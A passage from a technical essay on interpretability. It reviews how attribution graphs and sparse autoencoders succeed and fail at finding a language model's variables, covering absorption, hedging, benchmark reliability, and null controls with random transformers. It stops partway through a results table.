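| Error in rebuilding MLP outputs (Haiku) | 21.7% |
| Rank correlation between a latent's influence on another in the graph and the effect of ablating it | 0.72 |
| Similarity in direction of a disturbance's effects, one layer later (1 is identical) | about 0.8 |
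| Prompts that gave satisfying insight (Haiku) | about a quarter |

The 50% was measured on deliberately hard prompts, which the original model answered correctly but with less than 80% confidence. An error at any layer can change the answer, so the figure is rather good for a model with all of its MLP layers replaced. It applies only to the small model, and the transcoder for Haiku has nearly twice the reconstruction error.

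Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much influence flows through error terms. *Completeness* is the share of input that comes from latents and tokens rather than errors, with more weight on influential units. *Replacement* is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt's tokens. In one example graph for the 18-layer model, completeness was 0.80 and replacement was 0.61, so 39% of the influence began in error terms, which can't be interpreted. Replacement is lower because losses multiply across steps. If 80% of the input is accounted for at each step, only 51% remains accounted for after three steps.

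For the same prompt, separate transcoders at each layer had similar completeness (0.78) but a replacement score of 0.37. Their paths are longer because the same feature can recur in successive layers. On an analogy asking for the country of Copenhagen, graphs from separate transcoders show latents for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing one another over several layers, but the cross-layer graph does not. If the original model uses this reinforcement, the cross-layer graph is less faithful to it, although its shorter paths make it simpler.

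The correlation of 0.72, averaged over 20 prompts, means the graphs are a useful guide to which latents affect which. But the two models' responses to a disturbance diverge over later layers, and the size of the response can be badly wrong. The researchers also tested groups of latents more than single ones, and typically reported the range of layers where the effect was largest, so these tests can't confirm much of what the graphs predict.

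Lindsey and colleagues used their own judgement to decide what counted as "satisfying insight", which they say is hard to quantify. They chose their published cases from the successes and offer them as proof that certain mechanisms exist, not as a sample of how the model usually works. However, they labelled and grouped the features before measuring the effects of interventions, so they could not adjust a description to fit the result.

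Other groups can now check such claims. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a library that draws attribution graphs for open models, and Neuronpedia, a site for exploring latents, has published replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations. But according to Anthropic, understanding a circuit takes a few hours of human effort, even for a prompt of a few dozen words.

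### What falls outside the graphs

The graphs' largest gap is that they treat attention patterns as fixed and don't explain how the model computes them. For example, Haiku answers B when asked which year the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph attributes this answer to the letter itself and to a latent active on the tokens after "(B)". It doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as the right answer, because that happened when the model computed where to attend. Ameisen and colleagues found many such prompts and call their graphs essentially useless for them.

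Error terms can also hide the computation that researchers want to trace. When the team disguised a request for malware with scrambled capitals and letters, the model still refused. But nearly all the graph's units on the scrambled words were error terms, so the team could not trace what had triggered the refusal.

A graph also contains only active latents, but part of an explanation may be that a latent is inactive. For example, Haiku has latents for being unable to answer a question. These are active by default, and latents for familiar names suppress them. To explain a confident wrong answer, a researcher has to know what turned these latents off, but the graph will include them only if the researcher already suspects they matter and adds them.

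Besides these gaps, a graph describes one prompt, whereas a program's instructions apply to every input. Researchers can read general connections off the transcoder's weights, but many of the largest link latents that are never active together. These connections are a side effect of packing millions of directions into one residual stream, and they never affect the output. The team therefore multiplies each weight $V_{ij}$ by a measure of how active source $i$ is when target $j$ is active:

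$$V_{ij}\times\frac{\text{average of } z_i z_j}{\text{average of } z_j}$$

If the two latents never occur together, the result is zero. For a latent that promotes names of games, this removed most of the unrelated connections. However, the ranking now depends heavily on which latents occur together in text, not only on the model. It also misses inhibition, because a latent that always switches another off never occurs with it, so their connection scores zero even though it is strong.

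General variables can also be hard to find because the dictionary may split them into pieces. The team wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no latent that was active on all of them, and larger transcoders had narrower latents. It is also possible that the model has no general variable for saying "during".

### Circles, and how a dictionary divides them

A dictionary is sure to split a variable that isn't a single direction, such as the circle that represents the days of the week. Engels and colleagues found this circle by grouping SAE latents with similar directions and plotting what each group reconstructed. They then asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. Changing the activation within the circle changed the models' answers, which is evidence that the models compute with it.

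If the seven days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle, neighbouring days are 51.4 degrees apart, and "two days later" is a rotation by 102.9 degrees. One small matrix of weights performs that rotation for any starting day, including Saturday, which it takes to Monday. A straight line of days ending at Saturday would have no position for two days later.

Suppose an SAE has one latent for each day, pointing at that day's place on the circle. The latent for Monday has a reading of 1 on Monday, 0.62 on Sunday and Tuesday, and negative values on the other days. With a threshold of 0.7, it is active only on Monday. The seven latents are easy to describe and would pass most tests of their descriptions, and suppressing one would affect the model's answers to questions about that day. But the rule for adding two days becomes seven connections that look unrelated, from Monday to Wednesday,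 Tuesday to Thursday and so on. Although the list of latents is accurate, it doesn't show the order of the days, which is represented only in the angles between the latents' directions.

### Counting characters in a line

A longer curve appears in how a language model handles line breaks. Much text on the internet has a fixed line width. To predict where its lines end, a model has to count characters, although it receives only tokens. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026). In one of their prompts, the lines are at most 50 characters wide and the last has reached 42. The word "tin" would fit, but "aluminum" would bring the line to 51 characters, so the model breaks the line before it.

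The average residual stream activations for character counts from 1 to 150 lie along a twisting curve rather than a single direction, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variation. A linear probe still predicts the count from the residual stream almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ (explained variance) of 0.985. It can do so because a curve that winds like a spring advances steadily along its axis.

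The researchers tested the curve by intervention. They subtracted the average activation for the true count and added the average for another count $c$:

$$h' = h - \mu_{\text{true}} + \mu_c$$

This intervention changed whether the model broke the line before "aluminum", even when they restricted it to the six dimensions. Removing those dimensions made predictions much worse where the next token was a line break and had little effect elsewhere.

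The model uses the extra dimensions to compare the count with the line width. An attention head compares quantities by taking dot products. If the model stored both quantities as plain numbers, a dot product would multiply them, and a count of 45 would score higher against a width of 100 than against a width of 50, even though the 50-character line is the one about to end. Because both quantities lie on curves, the head can rotate one representation to line up with the other when the count is slightly below the width. In the residual stream, the directions for count and width have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. After the head's weights transform them, the similarity is close to 1 at the right offset. One such head can't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, but several heads with different offsets can together.

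The dictionary represents this curve with ten latents. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters, the next from about 45 to 65, and the ranges widen as the count grows. Two or three are active at a time, and their relative strengths indicate where the count falls. Together, the ten latents reconstruct the average activations well, with slight kinks where one latent takes over from another. A reader who saw only the latents' descriptions would think the model sorts lines into rough length categories.

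Gurnee and colleagues regard the latents and the curve as two valid descriptions of the same thing. The curve explains the comparison with line width in one step, while the latents require many pairwise connections. The team calls the extra pieces and connections a "complexity tax" on dictionaries. But they found the latents first. They had started with probes and interventions and made little progress because they were looking for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly, and they used the attribution graph to find the right ones. They could then plot the curve because characters are easy to count, which gave them a scale to plot along, but most of what a model represents has no comparable scale.

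The exact shape is less certain than the six dimensions. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) compares a model's activations with a fixed, idealised helix. The match dropped sharply across all counts from 20 to 300, with the helix explaining only 18% of the variation. Removing the helix's dimensions did little harm at narrower line widths and more as lines got wider. Researchers can therefore impose a tidy curve on the activations, just as they can impose a tidy list of latents, so the curve needs the same tests.

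### Features that do not add up to the activation

In the cases so far, the latents add up to the activation, even if they divide a variable awkwardly. Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, argues that the variables a model computes with need not add up to the activation.

He imagines a model with a thousand features for animals, such as "elephant" and "parrot", in a fifty-dimensional space. The dimensions correspond to attributes such as size and furriness, and each animal's direction is a weighted sum of them. Some later computations use the animal directions, for instance to recall facts about elephants, while others use the attributes. The size direction might also be used for houses and economies, and the furriness direction for allergies. Both kinds of feature are variables by this section's standard, because later parts of the model use them.

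A version with two attributes shows the problem. Let size be the direction (1, 0) and greyness (0, 1), and let the elephant direction be (0.8, 0.6). On a text about an elephant, the activation is (0.8, 0.6). A computation that reads the elephant direction gets 1, one that reads size gets 0.8, and one that reads greyness gets 0.6. If a dictionary contains all three directions with those values, it rebuilds

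$$1\,(0.8,\,0.6) + 0.8\,(1,\,0) + 0.6\,(0,\,1) = (1.6,\,1.2)$$

which is twice the activation. To get the right total, the dictionary has to use different values, and then its latents no longer hold the numbers that the model's computations read.

The dictionary could keep only the animals. A sparsity penalty would favour this here, because the penalty is smaller for one latent at 1 than for two that add up to 1.4. In the full example, a computation that uses size would then have connections from a thousand animals. If the dictionary kept only the attributes, every fact about elephants would depend on up to fifty latents. It could keep both sets if all the values were halved, but then the elephant computation would get half of its input from the elephant latent and half from the attributes, and everything in the graph would look complicated.

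Several people replied that the attributes are the real variables in this model and that "elephant" is only a name for a common combination of them. The model could not distinguish an elephant from a rabbit with exactly the same attributes. Bushnaq answers that the difficulty remains even if one adds fifty dimensions in which each animal has its own random direction, which gives it an identity separate from its attributes. He also notes that the same argument would make neurons the base units, because every feature is some combination of neurons. That doesn't make a list of neurons a good account of the computation.

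A better reply is to accept the example and argue that a dictionary can be useful even if its latents don't match the structure of the model's computation. People want to know which concepts a model represents, and they can learn that from a dictionary of animals. The dictionary also keeps the information about size. A researcher who notices that a later computation responds to elephants, whales and houses in proportion to their size can recover that attribute by grouping the latents, much as Lindsey and colleagues grouped theirs and Gurnee and colleagues assembled a curve from ten pieces.

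The reply works for the claim that latents are describable and informative, but accepting it means giving up the claim that a dictionary lists the model's variables. The grouping depends on what later layers do, and a dictionary trained only to reconstruct activations uses no information about those layers. Bushnaq suggests first breaking the model's weights into simple computations, then finding which directions each one reads and writes. His example is a thought experiment, and he only guesses that real models are like it. To measure how often dictionaries fail in this way, researchers need models whose variables they already know.

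## Testing features where the right answer is known

Researchers test dictionary methods in settings where they have a list of the true variables, or at least correct labels, because nobody has such a list for a language model. The most artificial setting is synthetic data, for which researchers choose the features in advance. Models of board games are more natural, since the network learns its own representations but the rules still determine what is true of the board. The most realistic setting is an ordinary language model on a narrow task or a labelled concept, where the "right answer" is partly a guess about what the model's variables are.

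### Activations built from known features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, created artificial activations for which the linear representation hypothesis is true by construction. They chose 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions, one for each feature. To make an activation, they chose at random which features were active, gave each a value, and added up their directions, weighted by those values. About 34 features are active at a time. Some features are far more common than others, and some tend to occur together. Two thirds of the features belong to trees, where a child can be active only if its parent is, and siblings are never active together. "Dog" and "bird", for example, would both be children of "animal".

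They trained SAEs with 4,096 latents on 200 million of these activations. The dictionary is deliberately too small, because they assume that SAEs for language models also have fewer latents than the model has features. One of their scores pairs each latent with a different true feature and averages the cosine similarity between the two directions. The other treats each latent as a detector for the feature its direction matches best:

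$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Precision and recall are what Bricken and colleagues called specificity and sensitivity when they tested for Arabic script. A latent with no false positives that misses 40% of the occurrences has an F1 score of 0.75.

The best design, the Matryoshka SAE, reached an F1 of about 0.88. Linear probes trained with the correct labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. Interference between overlapping directions can't explain most of this gap, because the probes face the same interference. The form of the SAE's encoder can't explain it either, because each row has the same form as a linear probe and could in principle hold the same weights. The training objective seems to lead the SAE to the wrong weights.

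Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed the activations better than any other design but did poorly on both measures of the features. These SAEs choose latents one at a time, subtracting each one's contribution before choosing the next. When the researchers packed the features into fewer dimensions, the SAEs explained more of the variance but found the features less accurately, apparently because they exploited the overlaps between features. This supports Bricken and colleagues' 2023 decision to avoid stronger algorithms.

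A dictionary might fail on a real model because the model's features aren't directions. The benchmark's features are directions by design, so a failure there must have another cause. But we can't tell from the benchmark how much of the failure on real models has that same cause. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had to guess how much hierarchy, correlation and superposition to include, and they warn that real networks may contain structure nobody has thought to simulate.

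### Using known features to check the benchmarks

Researchers can also use known answers to check whether the usual tests of dictionaries measure quality. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained 35 SAEs of five designs on the same synthetic data and scored them with tests adapted from SAEBench, the standard suite. A working test should rank the SAEs roughly by their true quality.

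Sparse probing trains a classifier on a few latents to recognise a labelled concept. Spurious correlation removal turns the professor-and-nurse experiment by Marks and colleagues into an automatic score. It trains a biased classifier, ablates the latents most associated with the unwanted attribute, and measures how much of the bias goes away. Targeted probe perturbation ablates the latents that matter most to one classifier and checks whether related classifiers remain accurate.

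| Test | Latents used or ablated | Rank correlation with true feature directions |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 4 | 0.76 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 10 | −0.03 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 10 | 0.65 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 500 | −0.64 |

Chanin also scored a perfect dictionary, built from the true directions and the true values. Spurious correlation removal ranked it below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs, even with only 10 latents ablated. When 500 latents were ablated on Gemma 2 2B, this test and targeted probe perturbation both gave SAEs lower scores as training went on. A higher score on either test is therefore almost no evidence that one dictionary is better than another. The original experiment provides stronger evidence, because a person read the latents before removing them and the classifier's behaviour changed as intended.

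Sparse probing has a different weakness: almost any dictionary does well, so the scores don't distinguish good dictionaries from bad ones. With 16 latents, nearly every SAE detected single features with over 99% accuracy, although the SAEs' average similarity to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Chanin could not check automated interpretability scores or RAVEL this way, because artificial features have no words attached to them. He also helped build the synthetic benchmark, and the results for spurious correlation removal changed a great deal when he varied the benchmark, so the exact correlations matter less than the failure on the perfect dictionary.

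### Models that play board games

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, used two small transformers, one trained on 20 million random games of Othello and the other on 16 million human games of chess. Both receive only lists of moves as input. The chess model still generates a legal move 99.8% of the time, and linear probes can recover the state of the board from either model's activations, so both models presumably track it.

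The team trained more than 500 SAEs for each game on the residual stream after the sixth of eight layers, then compared the latents with yes-or-no facts about the board. In chess, 12 kinds of piece and 64 squares give 768 facts about which piece is on which square, and the team added strategic facts, such as whether there is a pin. Some latents matched such facts with a precision above 95%. One was active when the player to move had a knight on f3, and another when a rook threatened a queen, wherever the two pieces were. Many others tracked only surface details, such as a particular token in the list of moves.

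A made-up case shows how the team's two scores differ. Suppose White's king is on g1 in 1,000 positions. One latent is active on 600 of them and another on the remaining 400, and neither is active on any other position.

- *Coverage* takes the single best latent for each fact and averages the F1 scores. Here the best latent has perfect precision and a recall of 0.6, so this fact contributes 0.75.
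- *Board reconstruction* finds every latent that is at least 95% precise for a fact in one set of games, then uses them together to rebuild the boards in another set. Here the two latents recover the king's position every time.

Board reconstruction therefore rewards a latent for a common arrangement of several pieces, while coverage penalizes it. Neither score is obviously right. Suppose a dictionary has separate latents for two kinds of castled position, both with the king on g1. If the model has a single variable for "king on g1", the dictionary has wrongly split it. If the model has a separate variable for each kind of position, the dictionary is correct and the researcher's list of facts is wrong.

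Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their scores depend on the researcher's preconceptions. For example, a model trained on Othello games tracks whether a stone belongs to the current player or the opponent, rather than whether it is black or white. A researcher who scored a dictionary of features against black and white stones would therefore mark it down for finding the variable the model uses.

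### Comparing a dictionary with one made from labels

A better check on the labels is to show that the model computes with them before using them to judge an SAE. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, did this for GPT-2 small and sentences such as "After Ana and Tom arrived, Tom handed the keys to". Earlier work had established that the model tracks which name appears once, which is repeated, and which comes first. The dictionary of averages described earlier comes from this study, and it rebuilds each activation from these three facts:

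$$h \approx \bar h + u_{\text{single = Ana}} + u_{\text{repeated = Tom}} + u_{\text{order = single first}}$$

Each $u$ is the average activation over all sentences with that property, minus the overall average $\bar h$. To make the model treat Eve as the name that appears once, the researcher subtracts the vector for Ana and adds the one for Eve. The researcher also knows the correct result of this edit, because they can write the sentence with Eve in it and copy over the activation it produces. In an earlier, 2024 version of the paper, editing with the labelled dictionary and copying the activation led to the same next word more than 80% of the time.

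For the SAEs, the team removed one latent, added another, and measured how much of the activation this edit replaced. The measurement was needed because a dictionary with one latent for every combination of names and order (about 100,000 latents) could make any edit by swapping the whole activation, without separating the three variables.

ReLU SAEs trained on sentences of this kind did much worse than the labelled dictionary, but Gated SAEs and especially TopK SAEs were competitive with it. This is some of the best evidence that an SAE can find variables a model is known to use. The setup made this easier, though, because the training text contained only the task and the TopK SAEs had exactly three active latents, the number of variables in the answer. In the 2024 version, ReLU SAEs trained on general web text controlled the model no better than SAEs trained on the task with their directions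 frozen at random values.

The same version describes two ways the SAEs went wrong. One is *feature occlusion*, in which a dictionary misses a variable because another one in the same activation is slightly larger. One attention head in GPT-2 small uses both the name that appears once and the repeated name to determine where to attend, and removing either has about the same effect on the answer. Over a wide range of settings, the SAEs found latents for many of the names that appear once but for few of the repeated names, whose vectors are only slightly shorter. As the team shrank the other vectors inside the activations, the SAEs found more of the repeated names.

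A small difference in length matters because the SAE's loss includes squared error. Leaving out a feature adds the square of its length to that error, so leaving out a feature that is 10% longer adds 21% more, whether or not the model relies more on that feature.

The opposite failure is *over-splitting*. The order of the names has only two possible values, but the SAEs spread it over ten or more latents, each active on a small group of sentences with nothing obvious in common. Makelov and colleagues found similar latents more often than chance would predict when they changed the random starting weights or the training sentences, so randomness in training doesn't fully explain the splitting. They also built a toy model in which the activations form two round clouds. An SAE with enough latents in suitable random positions gets a lower loss on these activations than the natural solution of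 one latent per cloud, however strong the sparsity penalty and however much data is used.

### A latent that fails silently

Spelling is a cleaner test than most because the right answer is available for every token. A language model receives "short" as a single token, without its letters, so it has to learn that the word starts with S. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) gave Gemma 2 2B a few examples of words with their first letters, then asked for the first letter of another word. They trained a linear probe for each letter and looked for the Gemma Scope latent closest to each probe.

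In one dictionary for layer 3, latent 6510 is active on most tokens that start with S and has an F1 of 0.81. But it is inactive on "short", although the probe correctly classifies the word as starting with S and the model can name its first letter. Latent 1085 is active instead, and its top examples are all variants of "short".

Latent 1085 looks as if it represents a single word, and its direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But on "short" its value is about five times latent 6510's usual value, so it adds about the same amount of "starts with S" to the residual stream. Ablating it damaged the model's answer far more than ablating any other latent did. When the researchers first removed the part of its direction that lies along the probe, ablating what was left had no significant effect, so the latent was also supplying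 the word's first letter.

Chanin and colleagues named this *absorption*, and Matryoshka SAEs are meant to prevent it. A small example shows how the loss function causes it. Let "starts with S" be the direction (1, 0) and "short" be (0, 1). The word "short" activates both features, so its activation is (1, 1). The true dictionary needs two latents, each at 1, to rebuild this activation. Another dictionary keeps the "starts with S" direction but replaces "short" with the diagonal (0.71, 0.71), so it needs only one latent, at 1.41.

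| Input | True dictionary | Absorbing dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Another word starting with S | 1 active latent, total value 1 | 1 active latent, total value 1 |
| "short" | 2 active latents, total value 2 | 1 active latent, total value 1.41 |

Both dictionaries have zero reconstruction error, and the second has a lower penalty, whether that penalty is the number of active latents or the sum of their values. The second dictionary works only if the "starts with S" latent is off when the word is "short". The encoder can turn it off by subtracting the reading for "short" from the reading for "starts with S", which leaves 1 on other S words and 0 on "short".

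A sparsity penalty normally favours the true directions because features are rarely active together. That argument fails in a hierarchy. "Short" never occurs without "starts with S", so the absorbing dictionary incurs no extra penalty on any input for combining them. In a simulation with four features, the SAE recovered all four perfectly when they were independent. When one could be active only alongside another, the latents for that pair showed absorption, and the other two were unaffected.

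The team found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones, and changing the width or sparsity didn't get rid of it. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) are more optimistic in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They trained SAEs with up to 131,072 latents on two embedding models (models that turn a whole text into one vector) and tested three hierarchies, including word prefixes. General features sometimes disappeared as the dictionary grew but came back when it grew further. At every level of each hierarchy, one of the two largest dictionaries recovered the features best.

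The two results may be compatible. Peng and colleagues count a feature as recovered if a latent detects it with an F1 above some cut-off, and a latent for "starts with S" could meet that cut-off while missing "short". Their theory also assumes a well-chosen number of active latents. Absorption helps an SAE only when it has too few active latents to represent every feature on a token separately. If a TopK SAE has enough, the two dictionaries in the table are equally good.

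### Too few latents, or the wrong number active

Absorption requires a separate latent for the child feature. When the dictionary is too small to have one, the parent's latent becomes distorted instead, which Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso named *feature hedging* in 2025. Suppose a parent lies at (1, 0) and a child at (0, 1), the child is active on a fifth of the inputs where the parent is, and they share one latent. If the latent points exactly at the parent, it reconstructs four fifths of those inputs perfectly and misses the child on the rest, for an average squared error of 0.20. If it tilts 13 degrees towards the child, to (0.97, 0.23), it adds a small error when the parent is active alone but greatly reduces the error when both are active, and the average falls to 0.15. Training therefore moves the latent to a direction that matches neither feature.

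Hedging is caused by reconstruction error, whereas absorption is caused by the pressure for sparsity. A wider dictionary could give the child feature its own latent, which would end the hedging but make absorption possible. In SynthSAEBench, stronger correlations between features raised explained variance and slightly lowered F1, as would be expected from hedging.

*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) examines how a badly chosen L0 can also produce wrong directions. If the dictionary in the last example has two latents but only one can be active at a time, then with the true directions it leaves out the child whenever both features are present, for a squared error of 1. With the directions (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71), it makes no error, so a researcher who compared the two dictionaries by reconstruction error would choose the wrong one.

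An SAE allowed too many active latents can reconstruct activations just as well without learning the true feature directions. In the earlier example of three features in two dimensions, suppose only one feature is active at a time. A TopK SAE limited to one active latent can reconstruct every activation only if its latents point along the three features. If it can use two, latents pointing right, left, up and down also reconstruct every activation.

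Researchers training on synthetic data know that about 34 features are active, yet 25 active latents worked well for most designs, presumably because the dictionary covers only a quarter of the features. Nobody knows how many features are active in a language model. Chanin and colleagues detected words' first letters best using Gemma Scope dictionaries with an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half. At lower values the latents were precise but missed many words, and at higher values they missed fewer words but were less precise. The best value also varied by letter, so a layer may have no single L0 that suits every feature.

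### Labelled concepts and ordinary probes

If a latent is the model's variable for a concept, it should detect the concept about as well as a probe trained on labels. No Gemma Scope dictionary matched the probes at detecting first letters. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025) made the comparison much more broadly, testing classifiers trained on SAE latents against logistic regression (an ordinary linear probe) on the original activations. According to Chanin, the classifiers built on latents did worse when labels were scarce, when some labels were wrong, and when the test data differed from the training data. One would most expect good latents to help under these conditions, because a classifier with a few meaningful inputs is less able to fit noise.

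SAEBench now includes a test based on this study, with 113 datasets. On a Gemma Scope dictionary of 65,000 latents, Chanin measured an average accuracy of 76.3% with one latent per concept and 80.0% with five. A concept can be spread over many latents, so a low score with one latent doesn't mean the concept is missing from the dictionary.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar failure in the same year, on a detection task relevant to safety, in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*. The team also announced that it was making SAE research a lower priority. The result carries extra weight because several of the researchers had developed the Gated and JumpReLU designs and trained Gemma Scope, so they knew how to train SAEs and had good reason to want them to succeed.

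An SAE's latents may do worse than a probe for two reasons. The latents may be distorted copies of the model's features, through absorption, hedging or a bad choice of L0. Or the label may not correspond to one feature. Chanin and colleagues found a dictionary with one latent for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for those that start with a capital "L". Each detects "starts with L" poorly, but the model may well have a separate variable for each case. The two explanations are hard to separate in a language model. In SynthSAEBench, the labels are the features themselves and the SAEs still do worse than the probes, which shows that distortion alone can produce a gap.

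### Discovering concepts instead of detecting them

Peng and other researchers responded to these results in 2025 by arguing that SAEs are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to detecting known ones. Anyone who has labels for a concept might as well train a probe, and it is unsurprising that the probe detects the concept better. Comparisons on labelled data don't measure how well an SAE finds concepts that nobody had thought to look for.

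The study of line breaks in Claude 3.5 Haiku is a good example. Gurnee and colleagues used latents to find the model's character count, which they could then test by other means.

Absorption does little harm to discovery. Someone reading through the dictionary would still learn that the model represents first letters, even if the latent doesn't activate on "short". The same gap would be serious for someone using the latent as a monitor. Occlusion is a greater danger to discovery than absorption. The SAEs that Makelov and colleagues trained on GPT-2 small had few latents for the repeated names, so someone reading those dictionaries could easily conclude that the attention head doesn't use them. The team knew that it does only because earlier work had already identified that variable.

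## Comparing with random networks and random dictionaries

For most latents in a language model, researchers have no correct answer to compare with. They can still check a test by running it on a case from which they have removed the thing it is supposed to detect, which is called a null control. If the score stays the same, a good score on the real case is no evidence that the thing is there. Bolukbasi and colleagues ran a null control on BERT and found that the top-activating sentences for random directions shared a pattern about as often as those for neurons.

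With sparse autoencoders, researchers can randomise either the model or the dictionary. Randomising the model's weights removes everything it has learned. If latents from such a model score as well as latents from a trained one, the score isn't evidence that a latent reflects learned computation. Researchers can also keep the trained model and randomise part of the dictionary, to test whether training the dictionary found anything.

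### Transformers that have learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model:

- the ordinary trained model;
- a model with random numbers for weights, drawn to have the same mean and variance as each trained weight table;
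- the same, but with the trained token vectors kept;
- the model as it was before its first training step;
- the trained model with a fresh random vector for every token it reads, so that a word never has the same vector twice.

The last version keeps everything the model learned but destroys the text.

Llama 3.1 70B wrote descriptions of 100 latents from each SAE, then used them in the fuzzing test to judge whether the right tokens were marked. For the largest model, the scores of the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the version given random vectors instead of text scored near chance. Detection scores followed the same pattern.

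The scores overlapped less in small models. Randomised versions of the 70-million-parameter model scored relatively low, and Bricken and colleagues had found in 2023 that scores clearly separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. But researchers mostly apply automated scores to large models, where the gap between trained and randomised versions was narrowest.

The latents themselves were quite different. One latent from an untrained model was active on "trainers", whether the text was about tennis coaches, training equipment or running shoes. One from a randomised model was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". To measure this difference, Heap and colleagues took each latent's top examples and calculated the share $p_t$ of its activity that fell on each token $t$, then the entropy of those shares:

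$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

A latent that is active on only one token has an entropy of 0, and one whose activity is spread evenly over eight tokens has an entropy of 3. Entropy rose from layer to layer in trained models, but it was lower in randomised models and didn't rise this way. High entropy alone doesn't show that a latent is meaningful, since the latents of the model given random vectors had the highest entropy and the worst descriptions. Only the trained model had a group of latents that were active on many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions. An average over all latents obscures this group because many other latents track a single word.

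A commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* says that several interpretability researchers accepted the results but attributed them partly to the scoring procedure. Their explanation is plausible, because a latent for a single word is the easiest kind to describe and to recognise from a description.

### How structure in the text passes through

If an activation is a weighted sum of feature directions, multiplying it by any table of weights $W$ gives

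$$Wh = f_1\,(Ww_1) + f_2\,(Ww_2) + \dots + f_d\,(Ww_d)$$

Multiplying a sparse sum of directions by a weight matrix changes the directions but not the values $f_i$, so the result is still a sparse sum, even if the weights are random. The residual stream also helps preserve this structure, since it carries the original token vector forward and each layer only adds to it. A word that is rare in the text therefore produces a rare and consistent pattern in an untrained network's activations, and an SAE can find it.

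Random layers may also add sparsity. When Heap and colleagues passed word vectors through a small random MLP, SAEs needed fewer active latents to reconstruct the output than to reconstruct the input. They did not determine which of the two effects matters more.

An SAE that finds a "Stark" latent in a random transformer is picking up information the network does hold. But a good description of a latent doesn't show that the model learned what it describes. This suggests that trained models should differ more clearly from random ones on tests that depend on more than the identity of a single token. On chess, Karvonen and colleagues found SAEs considerably better at recovering meaningful structure from a trained model than from one with random weights. Whether a knight is still on f3 depends on the whole list of moves, so no single token carries the answer. A random transformer also couldn't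 reproduce the experiment in which swapping Texas for California changed the answer to "Sacramento", because it hasn't learned any capitals. To challenge evidence from interventions, researchers have to randomise the dictionary and leave the model intact.

### Good reconstruction without the true features

Korznikov and colleagues began with synthetic activations, where they could count how many features an SAE had found. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions to serve as the features, with an average of 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20 to match. They counted a feature as recovered if some latent's direction had a cosine similarity of at least about 0.8 with it.

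| Design | Recovered, all features equally common | Recovered, some features much rarer |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | Almost none (3 of 3,200 for BatchTopK) | 7–9% |

The three designs in the bottom row still reached an explained variance of about 0.67 when all features were equally common. When rare features were included, all four designs reached about 0.71, although TopK recovered roughly five times as many features as the others.

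Features in the uneven data were active in anywhere from about one in 16 activations to one in 300,000. The most common 8% of features accounted for about 55% of all occurrences, and the rarer half for less than 1%. Missing the rarer half therefore adds almost nothing to an SAE's squared error, and nearly all the features the SAEs recovered were common.

The failure when all features were equally common needs another explanation, probably that 3,200 directions are a lot for 100 dimensions. Among 3,200 random directions, the closest to a given activation would have a cosine of about 0.33 with it, and so account for 11% of its squared length. By a rough calculation, choosing 20 of them one at a time, each to fit what the earlier ones left over, would account for about 90%, which is more than an explained variance of 0.67.

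The experiment shows that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee the right features. It is weaker evidence about how many features SAEs miss in language models. Korznikov and colleagues argue that a more realistic setting would only be harder, because the features in their data are independent of one another. But their data is harder than SynthSAEBench in one respect, since it has one active feature for every five dimensions rather than one for every 23. If active features have values near 1, interference on an absent feature is typically about 0.45 in their data and 0.21 in SynthSAEBench.

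They also ran their four designs on SynthSAEBench. TopK again matched the true features best and Matryoshka did worst, whereas Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found Matryoshka the best design on the same benchmark. The two groups used different scores and compared different sets of designs, but the disagreement suggests that the details of training matter a good deal.

### Dictionaries with frozen parts

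For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues trained ordinary SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B alongside three restricted kinds.

- In a *frozen decoder* SAE, every latent's direction stays at its random starting value. The encoder still learns when each latent should be active.
- In a *frozen encoder* SAE, the weights that determine what activates each latent stay random. The SAE learns only thresholds and directions.
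- In a *soft-frozen decoder* SAE, directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.

The results are averages over three runs for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160. Probing uses only the best one or five latents for each concept, and random guessing would score 0.5. RAVEL is the benchmark that swaps facts about cities.

| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | RAVEL |
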